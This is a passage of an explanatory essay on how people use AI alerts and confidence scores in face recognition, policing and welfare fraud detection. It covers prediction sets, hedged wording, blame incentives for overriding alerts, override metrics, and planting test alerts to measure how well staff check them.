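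An AI's confidence percentage helps people less when they have no knowledge of their own to add. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked online workers to predict people's incomes with AI advice. Seeing the AI's confidence helped the workers judge when to trust it, but didn't make their final answers more accurate, because they knew little that the AI didn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Showing the AI's confidence made no clear difference.

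In a study by Li and colleagues (2025), people's confidence in their own decisions also moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and this persisted after the AI stopped giving advice. The effect was weaker when participants learned immediately whether each decision was right. Guards rarely get that feedback, since someone they wrongly remove is unlikely to come back with proof.

### Sets of answers and hedged wording

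Software can express doubt without a percentage by listing every answer it can't rule out. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found in a randomised trial that people made more accurate decisions with these prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that were equally likely to include the right answer. Prediction sets vary in length, so people can see which cases are hard. In an experiment on labelling images, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the sets were most useful for images unlike those the software had trained on. For easy images, they were no better than showing the software's best guess, and sometimes worse.

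In experiments published in 2025, Cresswell and colleagues found that this kind of prediction set could widen the gap in people's accuracy between groups. Requiring the sets to include the right answer equally often for every group made the gap worse, because the software has to give larger sets for groups it classifies less accurately, and larger sets are less helpful. If a shop's cameras produce the set "match, no match" mostly for Black shoppers, the guard will question them more often, even though the software reports its uncertainty accurately.

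Language models can express uncertainty in words. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from an imaginary AI search engine. People agreed with the AI less often and were more accurate when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A bank that uses a language model to explain its flags should therefore test the exact wording, and the model must hedge only when it is uncertain.

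Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often a language model's answers were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a flag, one sentence about the main doubt may therefore be safer than a fluent paragraph in its favour.

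### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If a verdict changes what people see, one remedy is to make them judge the case first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask to see it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received the suggestion and an explanation. They tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

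Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, with less encouraging results. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at judging when to follow it. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Some professionals need little encouragement to disagree with an AI tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to fit a risk score. When they disagreed with a score, they pointed out that the algorithm relied too much on past records and had no information about the family's circumstances. They didn't object in principle to using such tools. Selten and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among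 124 Dutch police officers, who tended to follow AI recommendations that agreed with their own first judgement. Explaining the recommendations didn't change this.

So software could fail in opposite ways. A guard with no opinion of his own accepts the match, while a confident caseworker ignores a score that should have made her reconsider. Making people decide first suits the guard better. The shop could show him the two pictures without a score, ask whether they show the same person, and then reveal the probability. He would still know the software had found a match, because otherwise it wouldn't have shown him the pictures. The shop could fix this by mixing in pairs the software had rejected. Two extra pairs a day would take him less than a minute.

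### Why staff act on flags they doubt

A guard may read the probability correctly and still not act on it. He needs time to look for more evidence, the authority to let the shopper stay, and some assurance that he won't lose his job if he is wrong.

A slower or milder response to a flag gives frontline staff more time. Giving them the authority to override it is harder, because the person who buys the software and the person who uses it often want different things. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe the buyer as a "strategic decision-maker" who pursues the organisation's goals and the user as a "practical decision-maker" who oversees individual recommendations. A shop's head office may buy face recognition to reduce theft, and then judge each branch by how much theft it reports. The branch's guards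 would then have little reason to override an alert, even if the policy allowed it.

Employers' priorities affect whether staff override AI advice, even when staff have full authority to do so. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that didn't. In later discussions, participants often put their company's interests first. Telling staff that they may override the software won't achieve much if they think their manager would rather they didn't.

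It also helps if staff know which cases they are there to handle. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied people involved in automated consumer credit decisions and proposed a distinct role for handling special cases. A bank could give one employee that role on Friday evenings, with the power to release payments up to a set amount. The man paying his builder would then have someone to send his contract to.

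Blame is probably the largest obstacle. Suppose an alert has a probability $q$ of being right and there is no time to ask for more evidence. If the guard is blamed $b_1$ for wrongly overriding a correct alert and $b_2$ for acting on a false one, he protects himself best by overriding only when

$$q < \frac{b_2}{b_1+b_2}$$

The shop in the previous section thought that wrongly removing a shopper was twice as bad as missing a banned one, so it would want its employee to override any alert with less than a 67% chance of being right. But if he lets a thief in, his manager will ask why he ignored the system, whereas if he removes an innocent woman, he can say that the system flagged her. If letting in a thief brings him nine times as much blame as removing an innocent shopper, he will override only alerts with less than a 10% chance of being right. He will then ask a shopper to leave when the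 alert has a 60% chance of being right, although both he and his employer know that this does more harm than good on average.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people assign blame this way. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 50% sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73% did when the AI had found it. Telling the jurors how often the AI's findings were false made them less likely to blame the radiologist. An employer could protect a guard in a similar way by recording the stated probability with every override. A guard who ignored an alert looks less at fault if the record shows that the alert had a 40% chance of being wrong.

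Staff can also take the blame for mistakes that the software or its buyer caused. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, "moral crumple zone". The nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. For example, Facewatch blamed the Sainsbury's staff who removed Warren Rajah, but the staff also needed a procedure that made them look at the picture again.

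Employers should judge an override by what the guard knew at the time. If he compared the pictures, noticed that the banned woman was much taller than the shopper and wrote this down, his employer shouldn't discipline him even if the shopper later stole something. Full immunity would be a mistake, because a guard could use it to let his friends in. Acting on an alert should also require a written reason, because otherwise following the software would take less paperwork than overriding it.

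### A tool for welfare counsellors

The staff who most need to understand a flag may not work for the organisation that raised it. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors, who help people deal with welfare agencies. They wanted to build an interface that would help counsellors understand and contest the output of a welfare fraud detection system. They analysed what information the counsellors needed, worked out what the interface should do, then designed and evaluated rough and detailed versions.

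Counsellors prioritized information about the procedure. This fits their job, since understanding the model doesn't help a client if the counsellor doesn't know where to send an objection. They also wanted to explore the model's predictions interactively. Explanations had to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel on reading them. A parent who learns that software has flagged her for possible fraud may be too upset to look for the tenancy agreement that would clear her.

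The study found that explanations could help counsellors find grounds for contesting a decision and discuss the case with the client. Conversational explanations gave counsellors more flexibility by letting them ask their own questions, such as which record suggested that the client had moved. Human intervention remained crucial throughout, and contesting a decision also involved the client and the agency.

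These findings suggest a different use for stated uncertainty, though they concern what counsellors need and don't establish how many more wrong flags such a tool would overturn. An agency's caseworker can use a low probability that a flag is right to decide whether to investigate before stopping a payment. A counsellor could use it to defend her client, by asking why the agency acted on a flag that its software gave a 40% chance of being wrong. Agencies may be reluctant to show her the number for that reason. But if they hide it, she has to find the weak cases herself, and will spend as much time on flags that were almost certainly right as on doubtful ones.

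### Two teams that override equally often

The number of overrides can be a badly misleading measure of whether staff act on uncertainty. Two teams could each receive 1,000 alerts, 800 of them correct and 200 false, and each override 150, yet differ in how many of those overrides were right.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts overridden | 15% | 15% |
| False alerts overridden | 130 of 200 (65%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
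| Correct alerts overridden | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Innocent people staff act against | 70 | 170 |
| Precision after the check | 92% | 80% |

Team B's check did no better than dismissing alerts at random. Its alerts were 80% correct both before and after the check, so the team only acted less often, and most of the people it let go were really on the list. Team A saved 130 people from a wrongful approach and missed only 20 of the people it was looking for. A manager who saw only the 15% would think the two teams were equally good.

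The two override rates also make it possible to separate skill from strictness. Psychologists measure skill with $d'$, which converts each rate to a position on the normal curve and takes the difference:

$$d' = z(\text{false alerts overridden}) - z(\text{correct alerts overridden})$$

Team A's $d'$ is about 2.3 and Team B's is zero. If Team A became more willing to override but no more skilled, it could catch 80% of the false alerts instead of 65%, but it would also reject about 6.6% of the correct ones instead of 2.5%. That would protect 30 more innocent people and let 33 more banned shoppers stay. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is for the employer to decide. Encouraging Team B to be more sceptical wouldn't help, because the team would only override more alerts at random.

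A shop could test whether a probability on the screen makes any difference by showing it for a random half of alerts and hiding it for the rest. If staff use it well, they will override more of the false alerts when it is shown, but not many more of the correct ones. If the override rates for false and correct alerts rise by the same amount, the probability has only made staff more hesitant to act on alerts.

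### Planting false alerts

All of these measures require the organisation to know which alerts were false, and real errors may be too rare or too uncertain for that. The organisation can solve this by planting alerts it already knows are false. Airports, for example, insert fake weapons into X-ray images, and screeners press a button when they see a threat. The machine then displays a message that the weapon was a test, or that the screener missed one, and records the result.

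The practice addresses people's well-documented tendency to miss targets more often when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A later experiment found the same tendency in newly trained American airport screeners. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported a remedy that worked in the laboratory. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback made people more alert during the long stretches with few targets.

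A London officer sees a false alert even less often than that, about once in 200 alerts. If the force planted 200 false alerts in a year among its roughly 2,000 real ones, about 9% of what officers saw would be false. Officers would probably become more willing to reject matches, including some correct ones. The force needs to measure that as well, by planting correct alerts that show two different photographs of the same volunteer. It should also use volunteers for the false alerts, because using a passer-by's face would involve an innocent stranger in a police exercise.

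The planted alerts should carry the probability the software gives them. If a manager typed "99%" on a false match to make the test harder, officers would soon learn to ignore the number. Even tests with unaltered probabilities make the software look worse than it is, so as soon as officers record a decision, they need to be told whether the alert was planted.

A force could detect a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of false alerts officers catch by planting 200 with the probability on screen and 200 without it. Twenty alerts would show very little about one officer, because if she caught eight, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A force should therefore use the results to compare displays or procedures, not to discipline individuals. Officers who expected punishment would also start rejecting every doubtful match to be safe.

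Doing well on planted images doesn't guarantee that the whole procedure works. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, even though US airports already used planted images. Some of those failures happened away from the X-ray machine, so planted images could not have revealed them. A shop could run a similar test by sending in a volunteer who has agreed to trigger an alert. She would carry her own driving licence and object when the guard approached her. The shop would learn whether he tells her about the match, whether he looks at the licence, and whether he believes he is allowed to let her stay.
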